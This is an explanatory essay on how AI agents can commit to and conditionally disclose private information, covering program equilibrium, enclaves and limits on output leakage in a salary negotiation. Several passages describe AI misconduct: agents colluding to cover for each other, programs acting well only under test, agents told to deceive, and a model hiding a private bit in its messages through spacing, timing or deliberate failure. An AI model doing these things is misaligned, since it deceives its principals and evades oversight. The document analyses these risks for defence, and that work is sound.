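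Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The simulations act as imaginary earlier rounds of a game that the players play only once.

This method does not require either side to understand the other's program, so it could work even if that program contained a neural network. However, each side needs a copy of the other's program that it can run, and the copy has to behave in the simulation as it would in the real exchange. If the employer's program could detect a simulation, it could share data there and withhold it in the real exchange. Running a chain of 20 small programs takes little time, but if each step runs a large language model through a long task, the cost could exceed the value of the exchange.

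The basic design can also fail with three players. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 1 − ε, and ε is 5%, each program starts 1.9 new simulations on average. After ten levels, about 600 would be running at once, and the process may never end. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, consider simulating only one randomly chosen player, but this fails in some games. Suppose player 1 must penalise cheats and sees player 2 withhold in a simulation. Player 1 can't tell whether to penalise player 2 for cheating or player 3 for cheating earlier and being punished by player 2.

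Their solution gives all the programs access to the same sequence of random numbers. Each program reads the sequence until it reaches a number below ε, and the position of that number determines which imaginary round the program is in. It then simulates all the players in earlier rounds by passing them a shortened sequence. Every simulation takes place in an earlier round than the program that started it, so the process has to end.

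With shared random numbers, such programs can reach any payoffs that give each player strictly more than the others could limit them to. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared random numbers, simulation-based programs cannot reach every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem, though their own design still reaches more outcomes than Oesterheld's. Agents for three companies would therefore benefit from a source of random numbers that they all trust.

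### Experiments with language models

Researchers long studied these games mainly with small programs written by hand. Language models can now write and read the programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models could tell what a program would do from its code. They asked the models whether each of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

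The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed the comments and replaced the programs' descriptive names. It was still right 84.2% of the time when they scrambled every name in the code, so it wasn't just recognising famous strategies by name. Models did worse on programs that made random choices. The test also used only one, very simple opponent, and predicting how two complicated programs will treat each other is harder.

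The researchers then had agents based on Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other, in ten runs. Each run had ten stages, and in each stage the two programs played a ten-round game. The programs could read each other's code as they ran. Before writing a new program, each agent also saw its opponent's previous one. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their score, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to deceive where it helped.

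One game was the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs in the table above. The other was the Coin Game, in which players collect coloured coins on a grid, and a player loses points when the opponent takes a coin of that player's colour. All three kinds of agent generally scored best against the agents told not to deceive, which were exploited, but only moderately.

The programs read their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less after that. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents switched to simple programs resembling tit for tat, which respond to earlier moves and don't need to read code. The agents themselves still paid attention to their opponents' programs between stages, and only 9.9% of their later programs showed no reaction to the opponent's earlier submissions.

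Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated a population in which higher-scoring kinds of agent became more common. In the Coin Game, the agents that only maximised their score took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, the population could settle on either the non-deceptive agents or the deceptive ones.

These results show that models can write sensible conditional programs, but they are weak evidence that reading code causes agents to cooperate. Repetition can support cooperation even when agents can't read each other's code, but a candidate who discloses a salary figure has no later round in which to retaliate. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also cite an earlier study by Hutter, in which agents trained by trial and error could see each other's strategies and still failed to settle on cooperation.

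In Glass's game, each player's strategy is a short document in ordinary English instead of code. One player, the dictator, has an endowment of 60 and either splits it equally or keeps it all. A language model reads both players' documents and decides what the dictator's document requires. Each of the nine strategies played dictator to all nine, including itself, for a total of 81 decisions.

Claude Opus 4.6 made the decisions, and Glass then repeated them with two other models. GPT-5.6 Sol matched 79 of the 81 decisions and Claude Fable 5 matched 78. The documents totaled only about 500 words, and nobody had written them to confuse the judge.

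Six of the nine strategies, including "always share" and "always take", were weakly dominated, meaning that some other strategy did at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one. The highest-scoring strategy was Mirror, which shares with a recipient only if that recipient would share with it.

As with two FairBots, two Mirrors could both share or both take and still follow their documents, but here no theorem determines which they do. The model chose sharing, partly because Mirror resembles tit for tat, which starts by cooperating. According to Glass, an author of such a document would probably want this. But the result depends on how the model interprets the document, so two principals relying on it would want to agree on the model as well as the wording.

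Two of the best strategies also refused to share with each other, because their rules about how to treat third parties conflict. One punishes any player that shares with takers, including players that share with everyone. The other protects players that share with everyone by taking from anyone who would take from them. Both share with Mirror and with copies of themselves, and both take from a player that always takes. Two agents with well-meant but different confidentiality rules could fail to share in the same way, which is a reason to agree on one set of rules before exchanging data.

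Duclaux and colleagues studied how much the programs need to know about each other. They checked their mathematics in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of Lean code. They then computed the equilibria of a prisoner's dilemma with eight available programs, including a FairBot with a limited proof search.

When the programs could read each other fully, there were three groups of equilibria. In the first, both sides always cooperated. The second was a single equilibrium in which both cooperated 11 times out of 18. In the third, both always defected. In simulations where successful programs spread, every starting population ended in full cooperation. The outcomes of two pairings depend on an unsolved question about the length of proofs, and these results assume one answer to it. Under the opposite assumption,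 95.9% of populations still reached full cooperation.

The researchers then gave each program only a partial signal of which of the eight it was facing. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes. They also varied the programs' caution, which is how sure a program must be that it would cooperate with its opponent if it knew the opponent's identity, before it cooperates. At a caution level of 80%, with signals based on how the programs behave, every equilibrium was mutual defection at 47% transparency. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. The threshold was 14% at a caution level of 50%, while programs that required certainty needed full transparency to cooperate.

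This result differs from Bagwell's finding that a tiny amount of noise can destroy the value of commitment, because Bagwell's noise is random and a player can dismiss a bad report as a false alarm. In this experiment, a given program always produces the same signal, so a switch to a program with a different signal is always visible. With only eight programs to choose from, it is also hard to find a substitute that produces the same signal but behaves worse.

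Duclaux and colleagues call this cooperation collusion because they worry that AI agents meant to check each other might instead cover for each other. Transparency that helps two salary agents keep a bargain could also help them collude against their principals. The researchers acknowledge a large gap between their toy programs and language models.

### How an interaction contract differs from a program

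In the salary check, each agent sends its figure only if the other has accepted exactly the same terms, which they can confirm by comparing hashes. This is close to the matching program, but exact matching is much less of a problem here because the agents can copy the contract, while two programmers working separately will almost never write the same text. If a word differs, the agents find out before any data moves and can correct it. The contract is also short enough for both agents and both principals to read.

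The agents themselves are much harder to read. A language model's behaviour comes largely from its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Feeding one network's weights into another is impractical, and quite different weights can produce the same behaviour, a problem Lin and colleagues call a "representational bottleneck". Comparing weights wouldn't help much either, because the candidate and the employer might both use the same model, with identical weights but opposing instructions.

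Cooper and colleagues suggest that program games could also describe language models if we treat the prompts as the programs. Prompts are at least readable, but the candidate's prompt contains the figure 92,000, so showing it to the employer would reveal the secret.

A more basic difference is that in a program game, the submitted program's output is the player's move, so an employer that submits the matching program can't then do something else. An agent that accepts a contract can still break it, for instance by keeping a copy of a figure it promised to delete.

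Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can always switch to a program that looks the same to the other side but takes any action the player likes, the possible outcomes are exactly those of the original game, leaving aside random choices of program. In the table above, both sides would withhold. Duclaux and colleagues point out that testing has this weakness if a program can tell the tests from the real exchange, because it can then behave well only in the tests. A signed contract therefore needs a way to control what the agents do or to expose a breach.

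An enclave can make part of the salary check resemble program equilibrium much more closely. The comparison program is only a few lines long, so both sides can read it and confirm that it never outputs either figure. They can then use remote attestation to verify that the enclave is running it. Neither side has to understand the other's model for this step. However, the program can't control how the employer uses the answer, for example to set the offer.

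One reply is that agents don't need to read each other's code perfectly, because predicting each other's behavior may be enough. Lin and colleagues use language models as approximate interpreters of other agents' code, and report good results in coordination games and a cooperative foraging task. These settings offer little temptation to cheat, but arithmetic suggests the idea could also work in the sharing game.

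Suppose the candidate's agent shares only when it predicts that the employer's agent will share, and its predictions are right with probability r. An employer that shares gets 3r on average, because it gets nothing when the candidate's agent wrongly predicts that it will withhold. An employer that withholds gets 5 − 4r on average, because it gets 5 when the prediction is wrong and 1 when it is right. The employer does better by sharing when r is above 5/7, about 71%. At 88%, the accuracy o4-mini reached in predicting programs, the employer would get 2.64 by sharing and 1.48 by withholding.

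This assumes that an employer that wants to cheat can't make its agent harder to predict. If it could disguise the agent well enough to fool the candidate more than 41% of the time, the employer would gain more by withholding than by sharing. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's prediction test used programs from a public library that weren't written to mislead a language model. When the researchers told agents to use deception, some wrote programs designed to mislead their opponents. Accuracy on ordinary programs is therefore a poor guide to how well an agent could predict a counterparty that would gain from being misread.

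## Disclosing private information only on agreed conditions

Commitments to act are not enough when each side also has a secret. Suppose there is no salary check and the employer makes a single final offer. It would pay up to 100,000 and knows only that the candidate's minimum is equally likely to be any whole thousand from 64,000 to 127,000. A higher offer is more likely to succeed but leaves the employer with less. Its best choice is about 82,000, which would satisfy 19 of the 64 possible minimums. The candidate's actual minimum is 92,000, so they reject the offer, even though any salary from 92,000 to 100,000 would have suited both sides.

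The candidate could tell the employer that their minimum is 92,000. But a candidate who would take 70,000 could gain by claiming the same, so the employer can't rely on it much. The candidate could also bind themselves to refuse anything under 97,000, like Schelling's house buyer. But if the employer's limit were 95,000, that commitment would prevent a deal both sides would have accepted. This problem is general. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and a trade might or might not benefit both, no voluntary procedure can guarantee every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy.

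Proving the minimum would remove the employer's doubt, but the employer could then offer exactly 92,000. The candidate needs a way to show the figure only to an employer that is bound not to exploit it. DiGiovanni and Clifton build their model around this kind of conditional disclosure.

### Devices that decide what to disclose

In the model, a player's type is everything relevant that only that player knows. The candidate's type is a minimum of 92,000, and the employer's is a limit of 100,000. Both sides know how likely each possible type is, but each sees only its own.

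Each player then submits a device that can read the other players' devices, as in Kalai and colleagues' model. Here a device consists of a response function, which picks the player's action, and a disclosure function, which determines whether each other player sees the player's exact type or nothing. Both functions depend on which devices the others have submitted. The candidate's device could therefore show the 92,000 only to an employer whose device shows the employer's limit in return and then offers the midpoint, 96,000.

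By the folk theorem for these games, an outcome is an equilibrium for some set of such devices if and only if it is feasible and "interim individually rational". An outcome is feasible if some joint plan, which can depend on everyone's types and on a shared lottery, would produce it. It is interim individually rational if each player, knowing only their own type, expects at least as much as they could get if the others acted together to keep that player's payoff low while hiding their own types. Hiring at the midpoint whenever the two figures overlap meets both conditions.

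In the proof, every player submits a device from an agreed set. If all the devices belong to the set, they reveal their owners' types to each other and follow the plan. If one player submits something else, the other devices withhold their owners' types from that player and choose actions that minimize that player's payoff. The player can't expect to gain by deviating, because the plan already gave them at least that much.

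The theorem assumes that devices read each other without error and fully control what their owners do and disclose. It also assumes that disclosure is truthful, so a player can stay silent but can't show a false type. Françoise Forges proved a similar theorem in 2013 for devices that could not disclose anything. Her theorem also required outcomes to be incentive compatible, meaning that no player could gain by posing as a different type. Hiring at the midpoint is not incentive compatible, because a candidate who could state any minimum would say 98,000 and get 99,000. DiGiovanni and Clifton can drop the requirement because truthful disclosure rules out such posing.

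### A war that conditional disclosure prevents

An earlier version of the paper, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022), adapts a model of war to show why the condition matters. Two countries, A and B, dispute a territory. A proposes a split, and if B rejects it, they fight. A doesn't know whether B's army is strong or weak.

Suppose, for example, that the territory is worth 100 and each side loses 10 by fighting. B would win 60% of the time with a strong army and 20% with a weak one, so a strong B expects to gain 50 from fighting and a weak B expects 10. A thinks there is a 60% chance that B is strong. If A offers 10, a weak B accepts and a strong B fights, which gives A 54 on average. If A offers 50, B always accepts, but A gets only 50. A therefore offers 10, and a strong B goes to war.

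B could prove its strength by letting in inspectors, but they would also find the weak point in its defences. If A raided there, A would gain 5 and B would lose 15. Without an inspection, A wouldn't raid, because the weak point could be in either of two places and A would lose more than 5 by raiding the wrong one. After an inspection, A would offer 50, B would accept, and A would raid anyway.

| Payoffs when B is strong | A | B |
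|---|---|---|
| No inspection, so war | 30 | 50 |
| Inspection without conditions | 55 | 35 |
| Inspection only if A is bound to offer 60 and not to raid | 40 | 60 |

B gets 35 from an unconditional inspection and 50 from war, so it refuses inspection. With conditional disclosure, B admits inspectors only if A's device commits A to a fair split and no raid. A fair split gives B a share equal to its chance of winning, which is 60 if it is strong and 20 if it is weak. Both types of B do better, and A's average rises from 54 to 56.

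A's commitment alone would not have worked either, because a weak B would have claimed to be strong and taken the 60. If B could prove its strength without exposing the weak point, it would not need the condition. It would choose to show its strength, since silence would suggest weakness. But evidence that proves one fact often reveals another. For example, a job candidate who shows a rival offer to prove their worth also reveals who made it.

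Agents may fail to disclose private information even when disclosure would not expose a weak point. DiGiovanni and Clifton also consider an auction in which two firms both pay their bids but only the higher bidder wins. Suppose each firm's value for the prize is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the actual values are 80 and 60. In one equilibrium, neither firm reveals its value, and they bid 32 and 18. With conditional disclosure, the first firm could bid 1 and the second nothing. The first would then gain 79 instead of 48, and the second would avoid losing 18.

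### A program that discloses conditionally

The devices in the proof recognise one another by identity, so they are as fragile as Tennenholtz's matching program. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore build a more flexible version from Oesterheld's program, which shares with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates its counterpart. Their program simulates the counterpart to check whether it would disclose its type and then act as agreed. If the counterpart would do both, the program discloses its owner's type and acts as agreed itself.

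All the programs read the same random numbers, and the chain of simulations is certain to end once two draws in a row fall below ε. No program has access to its depth in the chain, so none can distinguish a simulation from the real exchange.

A cheat can still profit from the rare occasions when the program cooperates without checking. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that the expected gain is at most 1/(1 − ε)² − 1 times the highest payoff in the game, which is about 2% if ε is 1% and about 11% if it is 5%. A smaller ε is safer but much slower, because getting two draws in a row below ε takes about 420 levels of simulation on average if ε is 5% and about 10,100 if it is 1%. Each simulation can also start two more, so a naive version would be far too slow, although reusing results could save time.

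The other difficulty is that a counterparty who reads the candidate's program may find the figure 92,000 in it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the strategy code separate from the private information, so that a player can show the code without revealing the information. Alternatively, copies of the agents could read each other's full code inside a secure box and report only the programs' decisions. The box would delete its contents if a copy tried to pass on anything that another agent's program had withheld. An interaction contract takes the first approach, since both sides can read all the terms without seeing either figure.

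### The inventor's problem

Sometimes the private information is for sale. Arrow (1962) pointed out in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* that a buyer doesn't know what a piece of information is worth until they have it, but by then "he has in effect acquired it without cost". A buyer might instead pay the average value of that kind of information, but then the owners of the most valuable information have little reason to sell.

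Arrow thought the law could solve only part of this problem, because using an idea tends to reveal it, employees take knowledge with them when they change jobs, and it is hard to define the line between similar ideas. *NDAI* traces the same dilemma to Nelson's *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959). It also cites a study of 1,600 start-ups by Gary Dushnitsky and Myles Shaver, who found that many partnerships with investors never formed because the founders feared imitation.

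*NDAI* models the dilemma as a game between an inventor and an investor. Only the inventor knows the idea's value, which is between 0 and 1 (here in millions of dollars). Without an investor, the inventor could earn a fraction α of that value. An investor who has seen the idea can pay for it or use it for free. Using it for free is always more profitable, so the inventor doesn't disclose the idea and the investor doesn't invest. If the idea is worth $800,000 and α is 20%, the inventor earns $160,000 and the other $640,000 is lost.

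### Negotiating inside an enclave

The proposed solution lets AI agents negotiate inside an enclave. The inventor gives one agent the idea, and the investor gives the other a budget. The inventor's agent shows the idea to the investor's agent, and they bargain over a price. If both accept, the enclave releases the idea to the investor and the payment to the inventor at the same time. If either refuses, or they run out of time, the enclave deletes the whole session.

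Under the model's assumptions, the agents equally split what their principals gain over having no deal. The inventor's share of the idea's value is then (1 + α)/2, or 60% in the example. The investor pays $480,000 for an idea worth $800,000, so each side is $320,000 better off than with no deal. Showing only part of the idea would lower the price, so the inventor does best by showing all of it.

Alternatively, the inventor could use cryptography to prove selected facts about the idea and keep the rest hidden. *NDAI* objects that the buyer might not know which facts to ask about. A buyer who sees proof that something can lift 10,000 pounds and needs little petrol may assume it is a forklift when it is an elephant. An agent that can examine the whole thing is less likely to make that mistake.

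The enclave still has to be secure enough for the idea it protects. *NDAI* suggests dividing the secret among several enclave providers, so that at least k of them must collude to steal it. The colluding providers share the secret's value if they succeed, and each loses an amount C if they are caught. If p is the chance of catching the whole group, stealing is not profitable as long as the secret is worth no more than k × C × p/(1 − p).

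In the worked example, any three of five providers could steal the secret. The chance of detecting a breach is 0.5% for one provider but about 4.4% for a group of three, because larger conspiracies are disproportionately easier to spot. If caught, each provider would lose business worth about $7.5 billion. Under these conditions, an inventor would fully disclose an idea worth up to roughly $1.03 billion and reveal only part of a more valuable one.

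That estimate depends heavily on guesses. If investigators detected each provider's breach independently, the same formula would give about $340 million, and with a single provider it would give about $38 million. The limit should also cover everything a provider could steal at once. One salary figure might be worth $8,000 to an employer, but 5,000 of them would be worth $40 million.

### When the agents make mistakes

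*NDAI* next considers an investor's agent that misjudges the price by a random amount and is equally likely to offer too much or too little. The inventor's agent rejects an offer that is too low, and the budget caps the loss from one that is too high. In the example, the cap would be $600,000, the correct price for the best possible idea.

With no errors, the investor makes $200,000 on average across all possible ideas. Without the cap, the average falls to zero once errors can reach $400,000 in either direction. With the cap, it stays positive until errors can reach $600,000.

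Both sides therefore still do better than with no deal, even when errors are quite large. But *NDAI* claims that these safeguards preserve most of the gains, which doesn't follow from its model. Half of all errors are underpayments, and each one ends the talks, so even tiny errors would prevent half the deals. If errors can reach $200,000, the investor's average profit falls from $200,000 to about $56,000. The inventor also loses, because their agent would reject $470,000 for the $800,000 idea and leave them to earn $160,000 on their own.

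In practice, the agents could avoid much of this by making a second offer or, if the errors are small, by bidding slightly too high. The cap helps much less when errors are very large. In the most extreme case that *NDAI* works out, errors can reach twice the cap, and the investor profits only if the inventor, acting alone, could earn less than one eleventh of the idea's value.

A budget can also be a bargaining tactic. An investor who gives its agent only $200,000 commits to paying no more than that, much like Schelling's house buyer. The inventor might accept, since they would earn only $160,000 alone. *NDAI* suggests that the inventor could respond by disclosing less, or that the two sides could inspect the budget before they start.

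### How far the assumptions hold

DiGiovanni and Clifton's theorem applies only if players can prove whatever they disclose. Inspectors can count an army, and an employer may have a signed budget approval. But the lowest salary a candidate would accept is a preference, which no document can prove. The theorem therefore doesn't fully cover the salary check, and the candidate may still gain by exaggerating.

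An investor's agent can examine an invention directly, but it also has to judge what the invention is worth. In *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets*, Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues (2024) simulated a market in which agents bought passages from 725 research papers to answer questions. The agents could read a passage before deciding whether to buy it, and the system erased whatever they didn't buy. Agents gave better answers when they could inspect passages this way. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) lets the inspecting agent start another agent to buy more information before it decides, which might help it judge an idea that needs specialist knowledge.

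Agents may also fail to use the protection they have. A language model can't detect whether it is running in an enclave, so it relies on the text it receives. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) had ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, act as an inventor's agent and answer a buyer's request for technical details. Claude Opus 4.6 also scored every reply, including its own, from 0 if it revealed nothing to 1 if it revealed everything.

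| Information given to the agent | Average disclosure score |
|---|---|
| There is no enclave | 0.303 |
| There is an enclave, with no evidence | 0.445 |
| There is an enclave, and the attestation check passes | 0.468 |
| There is an enclave, but the attestation check fails | 0.091 |

All ten models disclosed less when the check failed, which is the safe response. When it passed, the results varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o's fell from 0.75 to 0.22. An unsupported claim of an enclave also raised disclosure on average, which a dishonest host could exploit. In an earlier trial with the board game Diplomacy, models that could negotiate in such an enclave formed fewer and weaker alliances than models negotiating normally.

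The models in the main test were not really inside an enclave, and an agent that holds back in its first reply may be negotiating sensibly. It is probably safest to have ordinary software, rather than the model, verify the attestation and release the secret to the enclave only if the check passes.

The remaining assumption is that the investor can't act on what its agent saw. Telling the agent to forget doesn't ensure this. In *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026), an agent told to forget appeared to comply in a single test, but a set of six probes recovered the information every time. An enclave that erases the entire session gives much stronger protection, as long as no information has already left the enclave.

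A party can even benefit from being able to forget. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, give the example of a shop that sells the same customer one item a day for two days. The customer values the item equally on both days, at somewhere between $0 and $100, but the shop doesn't know the amount. If the shop remembers the first day, a customer who buys then will face a higher price on the second, so some customers put off buying. In equilibrium the shop charges $30 on the first day, then $60 to those who bought and $30 to those who didn't, and earns $45 per customer on average. If it can credibly forget, it charges $50 on both days and earns $50. An employer that provably deletes candidates' figures might benefit similarly, because more candidates would be willing to use the salary check.

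Deletion can't erase what the investor learned before the session began. *NDAI* cites the Manhattan Project, where just knowing that a controlled nuclear chain reaction was possible would have helped rival programmes. Similarly, an inventor who has to mention a battery that charges in one minute to get an investor's attention discloses its existence without any conditions.

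## Output format: how much an agreed answer can reveal

An enclave can delete both salary figures after the check, but the employer keeps the answer. The output schema limits what that answer can reveal, here by permitting only "overlap" and "no overlap". A simple program outside the language model can block any other result. The limit then holds even if the model misreads its instructions or the other side manipulates the model.

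### Why a short list limits leakage

The entropy of an answer is how much it surprises the recipient on average, in bits. A result with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a fair coin toss carries one bit. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) gives the standard measure of how much an output reveals about an input, called mutual information. Mutual information is the entropy of the output minus the entropy the output would still have if you knew the input.

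The remaining entropy can't be negative, so on average an answer never reveals more than its own entropy. With K possible results, entropy is highest when all of them are equally likely, because each then has probability 1/K and carries log₂ K bits. An answer limited to K results therefore reveals at most log₂ K bits on average, whatever model produces it. That limit is 1 bit for two results and 4 bits for 16.

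In the salary check, the employer starts with 64 equally likely values for the candidate's minimum, or six bits of uncertainty. With a limit of 100,000, 37 of them would give "overlap" and 27 would give "no overlap". The entropy of the answer is 37/64 × log₂(64/37) + 27/64 × log₂(64/27), or about 0.98 bits. The candidate's minimum is 92,000, so the employer sees "overlap" and has 37 possibilities left. That answer reveals 0.79 bits, while "no overlap" would have revealed 1.25.

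The bound is an average, so an unlucky candidate can reveal much more. If the employer enters 64,000 as its limit, it will nearly always see "no overlap", and the answer reveals only 0.12 bits on average. But a candidate whose minimum is exactly 64,000 reveals all six bits in one answer.

### What else the recipient can observe

K must count every difference the recipient can notice. Under a two-word schema, an agent that can add 0 to 31 spaces after its answer has 64 possible messages, enough to encode the exact minimum. An agent that can choose among 32 distinguishable reply times has the same capacity. Even with a plain two-word schema, the option to stay silent adds a third result and raises the limit from 1 bit to 1.58 bits.

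The contract must therefore specify the exact text of each result, the length of the message, when it arrives and what happens if the check fails. It is safest to send a message of the same length at the same time in every case, and to count failure as one of the results. A network fault reveals nothing about the candidate's minimum, but a manipulated program could fail on purpose to reveal it.

*Taypsi* (2023) describes a similar problem in which Alice wants to know which of her numbers are below Bob's secret threshold. If she wants to reveal only the maximum length of her list, the program has to pad the list with dummy values and process those too, or Bob could learn the real length from how the program runs. Padding slows the computation, though the slowdown would be trivial for a single pair of salaries.

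Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages*, tested how well a fixed format prevents hidden signals. They had a small language model read incident records and write short messages that routed each incident to one of 16 destinations. Each record also contained a private bit that the recipient didn't need. The researchers made the model hide this bit in its messages, and a decoder recovered it in all 8,192 test rounds.

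They then put a trusted parser, which they call a canonical interface, between the sender and the recipient. It replaced each message with a fixed string for its destination, or with REJECT if it found no valid destination. The decoder's success rate fell to 49.95%, no better than a coin toss. The recipient's decisions stayed the same in all 57,344 comparisons.

The log₂ K bound can't explain this result. With REJECT there are 17 possible outcomes, or about 4.1 bits, which is more than enough to carry one private bit. The bit is protected because the correct destination depends only on the task, so the sender can signal the bit only by sending some incidents to the wrong place. Pandey and colleagues prove that if the private bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 for every destination, the leakage is at most twice the error rate. The sender made errors in 1.4% of rounds, so it could leak at most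 0.028 bits per message. This limit holds even if the sender and recipient share a secret code.

The salary check needs the same protection. A manipulated program could return "overlap" whenever the candidate has a rival offer and still stay within the one-bit limit. The contract should therefore specify the calculation as well as the permitted answers, and a fixed program should do the comparison instead of a language model. This approach doesn't work for recipients that need free text.

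### What a correct answer implies

Secure multi-party computation is a set of cryptographic methods that let several parties calculate a result without showing each other their inputs. According to *Optimal Accuracy-Privacy Trade-Off for Secure Multi-Party Computations* (2018), each party learns nothing about the others' inputs except what it can infer from the result and its own input.

An agreed answer can reveal a private input exactly. *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output* (Baccarini, Blanton and Zou, 2022) gives the example of two people who compute their average salary. If the average is 80,000 and you earn 70,000, the other person earns 90,000. This happens even when the cryptography works, because it protects the inputs only during the calculation. The *UN Handbook on Privacy-Preserving Computation Techniques* (2023) treats output privacy as a separate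 goal, and says the risk is nearly always that a recipient of the result learns too much.

The salary check would have this problem if its schema returned the midpoint of the two figures so that the parties could settle the pay immediately. The midpoint would be 96,000. The employer could double it and subtract its own limit of 100,000 to get the other party's figure, 92,000.

An average reveals less about each person when more people contribute. Baccarini and colleagues studied the calculation behind Boston's gender pay gap surveys, whose designers recommended at least five contributors. For a realistic spread of salaries, they estimate that taking part reduces the uncertainty about one person's salary by less than 5% if at least five other contributors are honest, and by about 1% if 24 are. A candidate dealing with one employer does not have the protection of a group.

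The number of bits is also a poor guide to harm. One bit from a medical record can reveal whether someone has a particular diagnosis. In the salary example, one bit can leave the employer's offer unchanged. Without the check, an employer that makes a single final offer does best to offer about 82,000. If it enters its true limit of 100,000 and the answer is "overlap", its best offer is still about 82,000, because the answer only rules out minimums above 100,000, which it would never have met.

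Now suppose the candidate's minimum is 70,000 and the employer enters an invented limit of 75,000. The answer reveals only 0.70 bits on average, less than when the employer enters its real limit. But if the answer is "overlap", the employer learns that 75,000 will be enough, so it offers that instead of 82,000 and the candidate loses 7,000 a year.

The honest answer can also harm the candidate if it reaches someone else. A recruiter who can offer up to 150,000 and has no other information would offer about 107,000. If the first employer told the recruiter that the candidate would accept 100,000, the recruiter would offer that amount.

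### Repeated questions

The contract allows only one session because six runs with invented limits would reveal the exact minimum. For a minimum of 92,000, the runs would go as follows.

| Run | Limit entered | Answer | Minimums still possible | Number left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95,000 | Overlap | 64,000 to 95,000 | 32 |
| 2 | 79,000 | No overlap | 80,000 to 95,000 | 16 |
| 3 | 87,000 | No overlap | 88,000 to 95,000 | 8 |
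| 4 | 91,000 | No overlap | 92,000 to 95,000 | 4 |
| 5 | 93,000 | Overlap | 92,000 or 93,000 | 2 |
| 6 | 92,000 | Overlap | 92,000 | 1 |

A series of answers can reveal more than a single answer, even when each one obeys the schema. If each answer has K possible values, n answers can form Kⁿ different sequences, so the series can reveal at most n × log₂ K bits. For example, eight answers with 11 possible values each can form about 214 million sequences, for a limit of nearly 28 bits.

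The employer could get around the one-session limit by opening a second account or comparing notes with other firms. Even employers who enter their true salary limits can narrow down a candidate's minimum by pooling their answers. For example, if three employers with limits of 90,000, 94,000 and 100,000 each run one check and share the results, they learn that the candidate's minimum is between 91,000 and 94,000.

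Another option is to require the employer to commit to one limit before its first session and use it every time, so that it learns nothing new by repeating the check. This matters more for a comparison than for an average. Baccarini and colleagues prove that an attacker learns the same amount from an average whatever salary it enters, because it can always subtract its own contribution. In a comparison, what the employer learns about the candidate's figure depends on the limit it enters, so it can learn more by trying different limits.

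Repeating an average can also reveal your salary. If a group calculates its average salary with you and then again without you, anyone can work out your salary by comparing the two results. Baccarini and colleagues found that replacing about half of the other contributors between runs protects you best. The second run then reveals about 30% as much about you as the first did.

A relay could also keep a running total of leakage. Xie and Li (2026), in *OCELOT*, give an agent a budget in bits for a whole task and count each disclosure against it. When the budget runs short, their system tries a coarser value, then a placeholder, then redaction, and finally leaves the item out. In their example, sending an airline a passenger's name and date of birth uses 2.6 bits of a 4-bit budget. The count doubles for a recipient that might misuse what it logs, so the same disclosure would then exceed the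 budget. Simple arithmetic keeps the total within the budget, but this protects privacy only if the bit values reflect what an attacker could infer. *PlanTwin* (2026) uses a cruder version, which gives each field a weight and blocks any disclosure that would push an object's total past a threshold.

A relay has to decide whether to refuse from the question alone, because a refusal that depends on the answer can reveal it. Suppose a relay withheld any answer that would leave fewer than ten possible minimums. If the employer entered 70,000, "overlap" would leave seven and "no overlap" would leave 57. The employer could therefore infer from a refusal that the minimum is 70,000 or less, just as they could from "overlap".

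The parties could also add random noise to the answer. Differential privacy does this so that changing one person's data can change the probability of any result by no more than a set factor. With a factor of three, the salary check would give the correct answer 75% of the time. One answer at a limit of 100,000 would then reveal about 0.18 bits instead of 0.98, but a quarter of interview decisions would be based on a wrong answer.

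Session limits are still needed when answers are noisy. If each run uses fresh noise, the employer can ask the same question five times and take the majority answer, which will be right about 90% of the time. Differential privacy does put a precise limit on how much the runs can reveal in total, because their factors multiply. Five runs allow a factor of up to 243. Differential privacy is better suited to averages over many people, where a little noise can hide one person without making the average much less accurate.

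### Ranges, exact numbers and free text

A more detailed result is more useful, but it usually reveals more. The table compares four formats for the salary check, where the candidate's minimum is 92,000 and the employer's limit is 100,000. The two midpoint formats can also return "no overlap".

| Format of the result | Possible results | Most it can reveal on average | Minimums still possible | What the employer can do with it |
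|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap or no overlap | 2 | 1 bit | 37 | Decide whether to interview |
| Midpoint, as a range of 5,000 | 15 | 3.9 bits | 10 | Also plan a rough budget |
| Exact midpoint | 128 | 7 bits | 1 | Also settle the salary |
| Note of 200 bytes | 2¹⁶⁰⁰ | 1,600 bits | As few as 1 | Also discuss bonuses and start dates |

The figure for the note uses a rule from *L3M* (2026) that a message can't carry more information than its encoded length. The limit is valid but useless for protecting a six-bit secret.

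Language models face a similar trade-off when they choose their own words. *SNEAK* (2026) scored messages on how useful they were and how much they leaked about a secret. Messages that referred only to a general category leaked less than specific ones but were less useful. None of the models it tested consistently combined high usefulness with low leakage.

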